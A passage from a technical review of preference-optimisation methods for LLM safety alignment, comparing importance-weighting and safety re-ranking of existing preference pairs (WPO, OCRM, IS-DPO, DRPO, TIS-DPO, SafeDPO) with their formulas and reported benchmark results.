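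Pessimism also protects against only one kind of failure, in that it can stop a rare harmful answer from becoming common. If the starting model already gives harmful answers that the old pairs don't show, a pessimistic method has no evidence against them and will leave them roughly as they were. Rashidinejad and Tian also describe the opposite problem, in which training suppresses a good but rare response because it lost a comparison by chance. They prove that POWER alone doesn't prevent this, so the full version includes the adjustment for rare pairs.

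Kim and colleagues suggest a compromise that needs only two rounds of fresh sampling. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which the developer computes before training. This distribution is found with a technique from the design of experiments, which chooses prompts and responses to minimize the largest uncertainty about any response's reward. The first round produces a policy with good coverage, and the second produces an accurate one. The method needs around $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, a number that does not depend on $C$.

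In theory, carefully chosen offline data can replace most rounds of sampling. Existing safety datasets are very different from such data. Building the designed dataset requires a known list of features and a separate calculation for every prompt, and some of the required responses might be text that no sensible model would produce. Kim and colleagues did not test this approach on a language model; their experiments used ordinary on-policy sampling.

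## The case for reweighting existing pairs

A developer can also keep every response and label in an old dataset and change only how much each pair counts. The more likely the current model is to write a pair's responses, the more that pair influences training. This takes little compute, because the developer only has to score the existing responses under the current model. With exactly the right weights, the old pairs would on average give the same training signal as a fresh sample. But those weights vary so widely that researchers working with language models always alter them, and the methods differ mainly in which benefits of the exact weights they sacrifice.

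### How importance weights work

Importance weighting is an old statistical technique for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the dataset, $\pi$ the current policy, and $f(y)$ any quantity to be averaged, such as a training loss. Multiplying and dividing by the old probability gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

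The ratio in the last expression is the importance weight. The two averages are equal if the old policy gives nonzero probability to every response the current policy can produce, which is formally true of any ordinary language model.

For a preference pair, four things determine how often it turns up: the probability of the prompt, the probabilities of the two responses, and the chance that a labeller prefers the first to the second. A change of policy affects only the two responses. The other factors cancel, and the pair weight is the product of two ratios:

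$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Suppose a model can answer a dangerous request in three ways. Kind A is a flat refusal, kind B is a refusal with an explanation, and kind C is a refusal followed by some of the requested instructions. Each kind includes many wordings.

| Kind of response | Old probability | New probability | Importance weight |
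|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |

Among 1,000 old responses, about 50 are of kind C. With a weight of 10, they count as 500, the number the new policy would have produced. The 700 flat refusals count as 200.

The proportions are now right, but 50 responses carry half of the total weight, which makes the results less precise. The effective sample size estimates how many fresh responses would give equally precise results. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 18% of the data, so 1,000 old responses give about as much precision as 185 new ones. For pairs, the share is the square of that, or about 3%, so 1,000 old pairs give about as much precision as 34 new ones. Only two or three of those 1,000 pairs contain two responses of kind C, but each has a weight of 100, and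 together they should carry a quarter of the total. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) applies effective sample size to reinforcement learning for language models, where the same problem arises.

In the previous section's example, 20,000 old responses contained only two cases of a harmful type that later made up 5% of the model's answers. Importance weighting gives each case a weight of 500, so together they make up the correct 5% of the total weight. But if one of the two labels is wrong, that error also counts about 500 times. After weighting, the 10,000 pairs are about as useful as 15 fresh ones. If the dataset contains no cases of the harmful type, there is nothing to reweight, so the lower bound for offline learning also applies to weighted data.

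### Why long responses make the problem worse

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between two models compound. If the new model makes each token 1.02 times as likely as the old one did, a 200-token response gets a weight of about 52, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 2,750. If the ratio is 0.98, a single response gets a weight of about 0.018.

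Real ratios vary from token to token. If their logarithms vary independently and roughly normally, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two models typically differ by about 10% on each token. The effective sample for 200-token responses is then about 14% of the data, or 2% for pairs of responses. If the typical difference is 20%, the effective sample falls to 0.03% even for single responses. Models with different training can easily differ by more than that.

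Successful training also increases the spread of the importance weights. Under the formula behind DPO, the ideal policy's weights relative to the reference model are proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, a relation that *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses to analyse reward models. A policy that has learned a lot from its rewards therefore has few effective examples left in its original data.

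The usual remedy is to limit the weights. In its discussion of earlier reinforcement learning methods, *EPIC* (2026) says that truncating the ratios lowers variance but introduces a controlled bias.

### Weighted preference optimisation

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the best-known reweighting method for DPO, drops the denominator of the importance ratio. It starts from a thought experiment in which the current model writes two responses to a sampled prompt, and the pair is kept, with its recorded preference, only if it is already in the dataset. After unlimited draws, each pair in the dataset would appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The last step is ordinary DPO on the kept pairs.

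Nobody could run this procedure, since a model almost never reproduces two long responses word for word. But multiplying each pair's loss by the same product gives an equivalent objective without any sampling:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta(h_w-h_l)\big)\big], \qquad w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The weights change as the model trains, but the training code treats them as constants when it computes each update. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which uses WPO for speech generation, explains that otherwise the model could reduce its loss simply by making both responses less likely, which would lower the pair's weight.

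Whole-response probabilities are far too small and uneven to use directly. If a model gives each token of one 200-token response a probability of 0.8, and each token of another 0.7, then the first response is about 400 billion times as likely as the second. Zhou and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean over tokens:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

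The two responses now have weights of 0.8 and 0.7, which makes training stable but removes nearly all of the difference that importance weighting is supposed to correct.

Another adjustment accounts for the model's confidence. A response that the model wrote itself should have a weight of about 1, but where ten words fit equally well, even the model's own choice has a probability of only 0.1. Zhou and colleagues call the correction weight alignment. The greedy version divides each token's probability by that of the most likely token at the same position. The sampled version, their default, divides it by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens, which is the average probability of a token drawn from the model. With ten equally likely words, this sum is 0.1, so each word scores 1. If one word has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the sum is 0.82, and the words score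 1.10 and 0.12.

Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of 63,000 pairs whose responses came from other models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2. They also built a hybrid dataset that included new responses from the starting model. The figures below are AlpacaEval 2 win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length and averaged over five runs.

| Training method and data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
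|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| DPO on old pairs | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| WPO on old pairs | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| DPO on hybrid data | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| WPO on hybrid data | 42.0% | 45.8% |

Reweighting the old pairs raised DPO's result by 3.8 points for Mistral and 5.6 for Llama, while switching to the hybrid data raised it by 17.3 and 16.0. Reweighting therefore achieved roughly a fifth of the hybrid data's improvement for Mistral and a third for Llama. Much of the benefit of reweighting came from weight alignment. On Mistral, WPO reached 22.0% without it and 23.0% with the greedy version.

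Compared with the old data, the hybrid data also had a strong additional writer, new labels and a stricter choice of pairs, so the whole gap can't be attributed to fresh sampling. For each prompt, the starting model wrote five responses and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo then scored all six. The chosen response had to score 5 or 6, the rejected one had to score at least a point less, and prompts without such a pair were left out. AlpacaEval 2 also uses GPT-4 Turbo, both to write the baseline answers and to compare models' answers with them, which probably favours models trained on its writing and scores.

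Zhou and colleagues also ran WPO on fresh responses alone. This worked better than training on the old pairs for Llama, but slightly worse for Mistral, whose own responses they considered too poor to imitate. The new responses all came from the model as it was before preference training, so they were fresh only at the start of that training.

Zhou and colleagues also tested weighting each pair by only one of its two responses. Using only the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while using only the chosen response usually did worse than plain DPO. It seems to matter more that the model might have given the bad answer than that it might have given the good one. For a safety dataset, this would mean that a pair is useful mainly when its harmful answer resembles those the new model gives. However, they point out that UltraFeedback has no safety component, and they tested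 only general chat. They also acknowledge that WPO does not close the gap with on-policy training.

### The missing denominator

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) objects that WPO leaves out the old policy's probability. The correct weight is $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, but WPO uses only $\pi$. The two are proportional only if the old policy gave every response the same probability, which no useful language model does.

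In the three-way example, WPO's weights before any length adjustment are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the old proportions and rescaling gives 58% for kind A, 31% for B and 10% for C, while the new policy's proportions are 20%, 30% and 50%. This is closer than the unweighted data, in which C makes up 5%, but C still has only a fifth of the weight it should have.

The lookup table introduces the error. The new model would write a response of kind C half the time, but the old dataset contains few wordings of that kind, so the table would reject most of these responses. It would match flat refusals far more often. The surviving pairs therefore reflect the old model's habits as well as the new model's.

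Because of the missing denominator, reweighting the pairs can be worse than leaving them alone. Suppose the policy hasn't changed, so the old pairs need no correction. WPO's raw weights would still cut the share of C from 5% to about 0.5%, because they are larger for responses that are already common. A developer trying to remove a rare harmful behaviour would want larger weights on rare responses. Length normalisation and weight alignment reduce this distortion by bringing the weights of the model's own responses close to 1, but Ackermann and colleagues say that all the scaled versions of WPO have the same basic flaw.

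They still call WPO a reasonable heuristic and find that it improves on DPO, but their results are mixed. WPO beat DPO in three of the six combinations of model and task, and fell behind it in both chatbot tests. On summaries, WPO raised the win rate of Pythia-1B, a small open model, from 43.7% to 47.0%, and that of Qwen-2.5-1.5B from 76.1% to 77.1%. Because WPO leaves out the denominator, a developer can also use it without knowing where the data came from.

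### Reweighting the reward model's training

In RLHF, the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses drift away from the data the reward model was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues address this with off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), which retrains the reward model on the old pairs, using the full ratio as importance weights, to make it more accurate on the kinds of response the policy now produces.

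They argue that without reweighting, RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. A reward model is always a simplification of human judgement, and training on pairs from the starting model finds the simplification that best fits that model's responses. After some updates the policy writes different responses, which a different simplification would fit better. Similarly, the straight line that best fits the left half of a curve is the wrong one for the right half, and adding more points on the left does not help. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. If it could, one set of scores would suit both policies, and with enough data the weights would be unnecessary.

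Weighting the old pairs by $w(x,y_w,y_l)$ makes the average loss equal to the loss on the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues bound the remaining error. Let $W$ be the largest pair weight, $C_l$ the largest possible loss on one pair, and $N$ the number of pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted reward model's loss on the current policy exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

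$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C_l\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available reward models could fit random labels on $N$ pairs. It shrinks as $N$ grows, so with unlimited data the error disappears. But $W$ multiplies both terms, and the second shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. A maximum weight of 100, as in the three-way example, can therefore require 10,000 times as many pairs for the same guarantee. With the weights that long responses produce, the bound is almost uninformative for a dataset of realistic size.

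The correct procedure would retrain the reward model after every policy update. Since that is too expensive, OCRM works in stages:

1. Sample pairs from the starting model, collect labels, and train a reward model in the usual way.
2. Train the policy with PPO for a long stretch, which in the main experiments was 100,000 samples.
3. Compute the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to the starting model's for each original pair, and retrain the reward model with these weights.
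4. Continue training the policy with the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from the policy at the end of the last stretch. Reset the optimiser and the value function, which is PPO's running estimate of expected reward.
5. Repeat the last two steps if wanted.

A large reward model labelled the data in place of humans and also judged the final policies. With two rounds of correction, OCRM raised Pythia-1B's win rate on summaries from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6%, and Qwen's from 80.5% to 89.6%. On a chatbot task, the gains were about three percentage points for each model. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judgements instead, OCRM's win rate was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO.

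Only part of this improvement comes from importance weighting. In a separate set of runs, PPO scored 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, without retraining the reward model, raised that to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after one correction and 71.7% after two. About two thirds of the gain came from the new reference point, and the weights added one to four points in runs with a single random seed. Moving the reference point also risks the drift that Kim and colleagues warned about.

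The weights in these experiments were also nearly equal. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 10,000 into 1.009. They tried powers up to 0.03, and every setting beat PPO. They used the full weights only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions in place of text, where three stages brought the policy close to the optimum while PPO stagnated. The language-model results therefore come from different weights than the ones the theory describes, though they do show that a very slight preference for relevant pairs may help.

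OCRM avoids the need for new labels, which can be expensive if people supply them. It still requires generating new responses, because PPO samples from the policy throughout training. It also requires the probability of every old response under the model that generated it. Ackermann and colleagues did not test OCRM on safety.

### Capping the full weights

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* adds the full pair weight to the DPO loss, with no new sampling and no reward model. The method, IS-DPO, mainly corrects how DPO penalizes drift from the reference model. While the policy is still close to the reference model, the DPO loss is approximately the sum of a term that separates the two responses and a term that squares the difference between $h_w$ and $h_l$. If the responses come from the current policy, the squared term pushes the model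 in the same direction as the KL penalty would. With old responses, this holds only early in training. In a toy problem with four possible answers, the two directions diverged as $\beta$ fell, and at the lowest values they could be opposed. With importance weights, they stayed closely aligned.

To control the variance, the method caps each pair weight at a constant $\epsilon$:

$$w = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\ \epsilon\right)$$

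The best cap in the experiments was $\log \epsilon = 1$, or $\epsilon \approx 2.7$ if the logarithm is natural. In the three-way example, that cap would raise the effective sample from 3% of the pairs to about 30%, but kind C would make up about 26% of the weighted responses when it should make up half.

IS-DPO raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data from 71.1% to 74.0%, as judged by GPT-4. In summarization with a weak KL penalty, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off.

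The likely reason is that IS-DPO gradually stops learning. DPO tends to lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and as it does, their importance weights shrink and the pair drops out of training. The paper compares this to early stopping. It keeps stale data from pushing the model too far, but provides no information about the new responses the model has begun to write. HH-RLHF includes harmlessness data, but the experiments measured overall preference and included no dedicated safety test.

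Work on reinforcement learning offers other ways to limit the variance. The common choice is to weight each token by its own ratio and ignore the rest of the response, which avoids the compounding but gives a biased result. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) finds this approximation too inaccurate when the data are far off-policy, and bases each token's correction on the text before it as well. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a token in fine-tuning data less weight if the current model would be unlikely to continue with the text that follows it. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) puts each old token through an accept-or-reject test that compares the two policies. Tokens that pass count as the current policy's own, with a ratio of 1, and the others keep their original ratio. Old safety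 pairs from an unrelated model are a harder case, because much of this work concerns data from a slightly older version of the same model, for which the ratios stay fairly close to 1.

### When the old policy is unknown

OCRM and IS-DPO both need the old policy's probabilities, which can be hard to get for the public safety datasets. Anthropic never released the models behind HH-RLHF. The models behind BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are easier to reconstruct, but a developer would have to account for the high sampling temperature used for BeaverTails and the mixture of three models used for PKU-SafeRLHF.

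When the source of the old responses is unknown, researchers often fine-tune a model on those responses and use its probabilities instead. Small errors in these estimates compound over a long response, just as real differences in probability do. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, reduce the effect of these errors by combining importance weights with a preference model, a technique from medical statistics and economics.

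They set out to estimate how often people would prefer the current policy's responses to the old ones. One way is to sample from the policy and let a preference model predict the winner, which goes wrong if the preference model is wrong. Another is to apply importance weights to the recorded labels, which goes wrong if the old probabilities are wrong. The doubly robust estimate starts with the prediction and then corrects it using each old pair. Let $Z$ be 1 if the labeller preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, $\hat g$ the predicted probability of that outcome, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ the importance weights of the two responses. The correction is

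$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_1 - w_2)\,(Z-\hat g)$$

In one pair from the three-way example, the first response is of kind C and the second is of kind A. The preference model gives C a 30% chance of winning, and the labeller picks A. The correction is ½ × (10 − 0.29) × (0 − 0.3), or about −1.5. It lowers the estimate for a policy that often writes C, because C did worse than predicted. Corrections like this average out to zero if the preference model is right, whatever the weights are, and if the weights are right, their average exactly cancels the preference model's mistakes.

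According to Xu and colleagues' bounds, an error in the old policy's probabilities affects DPO in full, and an error in the reward model affects PPO in full. The remaining bias in their own method, DRPO, is proportional to the product of the two errors, so if each is about 10%, the bias is on the order of 1%. However, the theory assumes that the importance weights are bounded, and the method can be noisy, as shown by a single correction of −1.5 to an estimate that must lie between 0 and 1. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap the weights.

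The DRPO paper tested its basic claim on film reviews, where the true answer was known. With enough data, the estimate became accurate if either the preference model or the old policy was correct. When both were wrong, it hardly improved after 800 pairs. On summaries, DRPO beat PPO, DPO and seven DPO variants in direct comparisons. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, one version of DRPO did best, but the version that used the Bradley-Terry model only matched DPO.

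Both components would probably be somewhat wrong for old safety data, and more wrong on the unusual responses that matter most. DRPO also has to sample from the current policy to make its predictions, so it reuses the old labels but still needs newly generated responses. The papers that introduced DRPO, WPO and OCRM report no safety results.

### Results on safety

The strongest safety results for reweighting come from *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't correct for the age of the data. DPO treats every token in a response alike, even though a good refusal contains neutral words and a harmful answer may contain harmless sentences. *TIS-DPO* defines an ideal dataset in which every token in a chosen response has the same expected reward, and likewise for rejected responses, then uses importance sampling to imitate training on it. The weights therefore depend on how good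 or bad each token is, not on the current policy's probabilities.

To estimate a token's reward, Liu and colleagues use two contrasting models, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, one inclined towards good responses and the other towards bad ones. The weight is

$$w_t = \exp\!\Big(\mu\cdot\mathrm{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\Big)\Big)$$

where the clamp holds the log-ratio between −0.5 and 1.5, and $\mu$ is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. Token weights in a chosen response thus range from 0.6 to 4.5. In the most successful version, $\pi^+$ comes from ordinary DPO on the dataset and $\pi^-$ from DPO with all the labels reversed. This means two extra training runs, but no new responses.

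Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were trained on two old safety datasets and tested on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as safe.

| Method | Llama-2, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2, HH-RLHF | Mistral, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 63.3% |
| PPO | 78.7% | 71.2% | 84.3% | 65.0% |
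| TIS-DPO, models from DPO | 96.7% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 92.6% |

PPO samples fresh responses throughout training, yet it did much worse than TIS-DPO, which used only the existing pairs. This is good evidence for reusing old data. Scores for helpfulness and general chat stayed about the same or rose slightly. When Liu and colleagues gave every token the same weight, Llama-2's share of safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF fell back to 74.9%, so the improvement seems to come from the weights.

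There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Llama Guard missed about two fifths of the unsafe answers in the PKU-SafeRLHF comparison, and Liu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from models that refuse too readily. PPO also depends heavily on its settings and its reward model. A lower-compute version of TIS-DPO, which creates the contrasting models by prompting one model to be harmless and then harmful, was no better than DPO on most of these tests. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the old responses and the model's own. When the model generated the training pairs itself, this version reached 68.3%, against 49.8% for DPO on the same pairs. Distribution shift can therefore still harm a method through the weights it estimates.

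*PORT* (2026), a later token-level method, shows a smaller improvement. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a safety classifier from the PKU group rated 55% of its answers safe, compared with 42% for DPO and 53% for the next-best method. Methods that adjusted the weights of whole examples did slightly better than those that softened all labels equally. However, the classifier still rated 45% of PORT's answers unsafe, and the comparison did not include PPO or iterative DPO.

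In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that a model may learn much more from one response in a pair than from the other, and that this imbalance makes it less safe. To correct this, their method uses mutual information, a measure of how strongly two things are related, to adjust how much each response affects training. They report better safety than competing methods with little loss of general ability. Like TIS-DPO, the method is meant to make better use of the responses already in the dataset, and it doesn't address how a model would learn about harmful answers the dataset lacks.

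## The case for re-ranking existing pairs by safety

Re-ranking keeps the two responses in a pair but changes the preference between them, whereas reweighting changes only how much the pair counts. The developer can swap the labels of a pair, make them less certain, or drop the pair. This helps only if the developer has information that the original labels lack, such as a second label that marks each response as safe or unsafe, or a signal from the internal workings of the model being trained.

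### Safety as a hard limit

PKU-SafeRLHF records which response in each pair is more helpful and whether each response is safe. These judgements often conflict. If someone asks for help with a burglary, the response that explains how to force the lock is more helpful in a narrow sense. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels alone, and only 39% of its answers to the test prompts were safe.

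Their own method, SafeDPO, aims for the most helpful policy that never gives an unsafe response. Let $c(x,y)$ be the cost of a response, which is positive if the response is unsafe. The objective is the usual one with a constraint added:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{such that } c(x,y)\le 0 \text{ for every } y \text{ that } \pi \text{ can produce}$$

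Earlier methods such as Safe RLHF, which trains separate models of helpfulness and harm and then runs PPO, limit only the average harm score. A policy can meet that limit while giving some harmful answers, if its other answers are safe enough to keep the average low.

SafeDPO enforces the stricter version of the constraint by building it into the reward. A safe response keeps its helpfulness reward, and an unsafe one gets a reward of minus infinity, which makes the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in DPO's formula for the ideal policy zero.

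Suppose the starting model answers the burglary prompt with instructions 60% of the time, a flat refusal 30%, and a refusal that suggests calling a locksmith 10%. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the locksmith answer's reward is 0.1 points higher than the flat refusal's, the ideal policy gives the flat refusal 52% of the time, the locksmith answer 48%, and the instructions never.

Nobody knows these rewards for every response, but the safety labels are enough to work out how they would change the preferences. A safe response now beats an unsafe one with certainty, whatever the helpfulness label says. SafeDPO therefore edits the dataset before training:

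- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the labels are swapped.
- If both responses are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

The model then trains on the edited pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, plus one optional term. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(h_w-h_l)-\Delta\big)$, where $\Delta$ is a margin the developer chooses. With $\Delta$ at 10 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the pair's weight in training starts at almost 1 instead of 0.5, and falls to 0.5 only when $h_w-h_l$ reaches 100. Training therefore keeps pushing safe and unsafe responses apart for much longer.

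### What the proofs assume

The *SafeDPO* paper proves three things. The first is that a large finite penalty does nearly the same job as an infinite one. Suppose rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and for every prompt the reference model gives a safe response with probability at least $\delta$. Then the ideal policy under a penalty of $C$ points gives unsafe responses no more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, provided that

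$$C \;\ge\; (r_{\max}-r_{\min}) + \beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

If rewards span one point, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model is safe only 1% of the time, a penalty $C$ of about 2.2 points is enough to keep unsafe responses to one in a thousand. As $C$ grows, the policy converges to the one that satisfies the hard constraint. The other two results are that the loss on the edited pairs equals the loss on pairs labelled with the new rewards, and that the margin doesn't change the optimum.

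These statements concern the exact optimum of the loss and reveal little about what a model learns from a limited set of pairs. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of losses from a policy that loses $C$ points for each unsafe response. SafeDPO's loss is one member, with the penalty $C$ as its margin. The proof that minimising such a loss recovers the ideal policy explicitly requires the data to have full support, which means that every possible response must be able to appear in a pair. This condition closely resembles the global coverage that Song and colleagues found DPO to need. If a kind of harmful answer is missing from an old dataset, re-ranking cannot supply a pair that lowers its probability.

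This condition still applies when the model writes its own pairs, as *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows with a case much like Zeng and colleagues' toy example.

SafeDPO also depends on the safety labels being right. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, the target probability is 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows. If an annotator has swapped the two labels, training pushes the safe response down just as strongly, and the margin makes this worse. Annotators probably agree more easily on a yes-or-no label than on the comparisons that BeaverTails annotators disagreed on, but no method that treats the labels as certain can correct for errors in them.

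### How SafeDPO performs

The main experiments used a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 3,000 pairs held out for testing. A cost model from the PKU group scored safety and a reward model scored helpfulness, on a scale where the starting model gets 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels gets 10.

| Training method | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 10.0 |
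| DPO, only pairs with a safe preferred response | 50.5% | 9.0 |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 1.0 |
| DPO, harmlessness labels and a margin of 10 | 93.9% | 3.4 |
| SafeDPO with a margin of 10 | 97.2% | 4.9 |

Removing the pairs that prefer unsafe answers to safe ones helped only a little. The model needs pairs in which the unsafe answer is rejected, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a pair's rejected response matters more than its chosen one. DPO on the harmlessness labels already ranks safe responses above unsafe ones, but it also learns from pairs in which both responses are unsafe, which may partly explain its lower score. Adding a margin to DPO on these labels closes most of the gap, although *SafeDPO* concludes that a margin isn't enough without the edited pairs. Without any margin, SafeDPO was about as safe as Safe RLHF.

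The comparison with Safe RLHF matters because that method samples new responses throughout training. Five people rated two answers from each model to each of 100 test questions. They marked 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers as safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the starting model. The two trained models were almost equal in helpfulness, at about 50%. With 200 answers per model, the difference in safety between them is too small to be meaningful, so SafeDPO matched Safe RLHF while only re-sorting existing pairs. However, SafeDPO had a higher rate of over-refusal on XSTest, at 12.4% compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF.

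It is less clear how far this result carries over to a developer with a new model. The researchers had fine-tuned their starting model, a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, on the same dataset, and Alpaca models wrote the responses in that dataset. The old pairs were therefore close to what the starting model would have written itself. SafeDPO did as well on models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, with 95.5% to 97.9% safe responses, but the researchers had first fine-tuned each of these on the dataset too. They also had to use a small batch size to fit Safe RLHF into memory, which may have hurt its performance.

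Nguyen and colleagues ran a somewhat harder test, training two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose writing is probably further from Alpaca's. SafeDPO again gave safer responses than plain fine-tuning but lost some helpfulness. Their own variant, which gives extra weight to pairs where a safe response beats an unsafe one, did better on both measures. But both collapsed when they raised that weight too far, and a very large penalty also did harm. Pairs in which both responses are safe seem necessary to keep the model's answers useful. The experiments included no iterative DPO, so they don't show what fresh responses would have added.

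### Training as a change of ranking

SafeDPO sorts the pairs once, before training, and the result is the same whichever model the developer trains. It makes better use of old labels but doesn't try to correct for distribution shift. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to correct for it in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking*. They hypothesise that DPO changes how a model ranks its possible responses much more than it changes what those responses are.

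A model might give eight different answers to a dangerous request, two of them refusals. If training makes the refusals far more frequent but leaves the eight answers much the same, sampling from the trained model would mostly return responses the developer already has. The developer could then draw responses once and keep updating their ranking, which takes far less compute than drawing them again.

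They support the hypothesis with DPO's formula for the ideal policy. In that formula, only the reward changes the relative standing of two responses, so they describe the ideal policy as an approximate re-ranking of the reference model's responses. The pairs in their set-up come from the reference model, so they argue that simulating the ideal policy requires only new preferences for those pairs.

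### A reward from hidden states

A separate reward model could supply the new preferences for re-ranking, but it takes a lot of resources, so Deng and colleagues use the policy itself. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The last token's hidden state can contain information from all the tokens before it. When Deng and colleagues fed safe and unsafe responses to Llama-2-7B and plotted the last token's hidden states, the two groups were partly separate in many layers.

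They therefore train one linear classifier per layer, in the form of a support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that best separates safe from unsafe. A small gating layer learns how much to trust each classifier and combines their outputs into one score, $R$. The training data is PKU-SafeRLHF. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the old preference pairs through the model and train the classifiers on the resulting hidden states.
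2. Sample several responses per prompt from the model, score them with the classifiers, and build new preference pairs from the scores.
3. Train the model on these pairs with a DPO loss whose labels depend on the classifiers' confidence.
4. After each batch, update the classifiers, because the hidden states shift as the model changes.

The method uses the old responses only to train the classifiers to recognize unsafe text, not to train the policy. The pairs it re-ranks are fresh samples from the starting model, so it still needs initial sampling but avoids repeated sampling.

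The last step also has a weakness, because it updates the classifiers on the current batch's labels, which the classifiers themselves produced. The updates can keep the classifiers adapted to the model's changing hidden states, but they add no outside evidence about which response is safer. If the classifiers mislabel a kind of response at the start, further training may reinforce the error.

### Soft labels

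Ordinary DPO treats each label as certain. The soft-label version, often called conservative DPO, assumes a probability $\epsilon$ that the label is wrong. Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, proposed it in 2023 for noisy data. With $u=\beta(h_w-h_l)$, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_\epsilon = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

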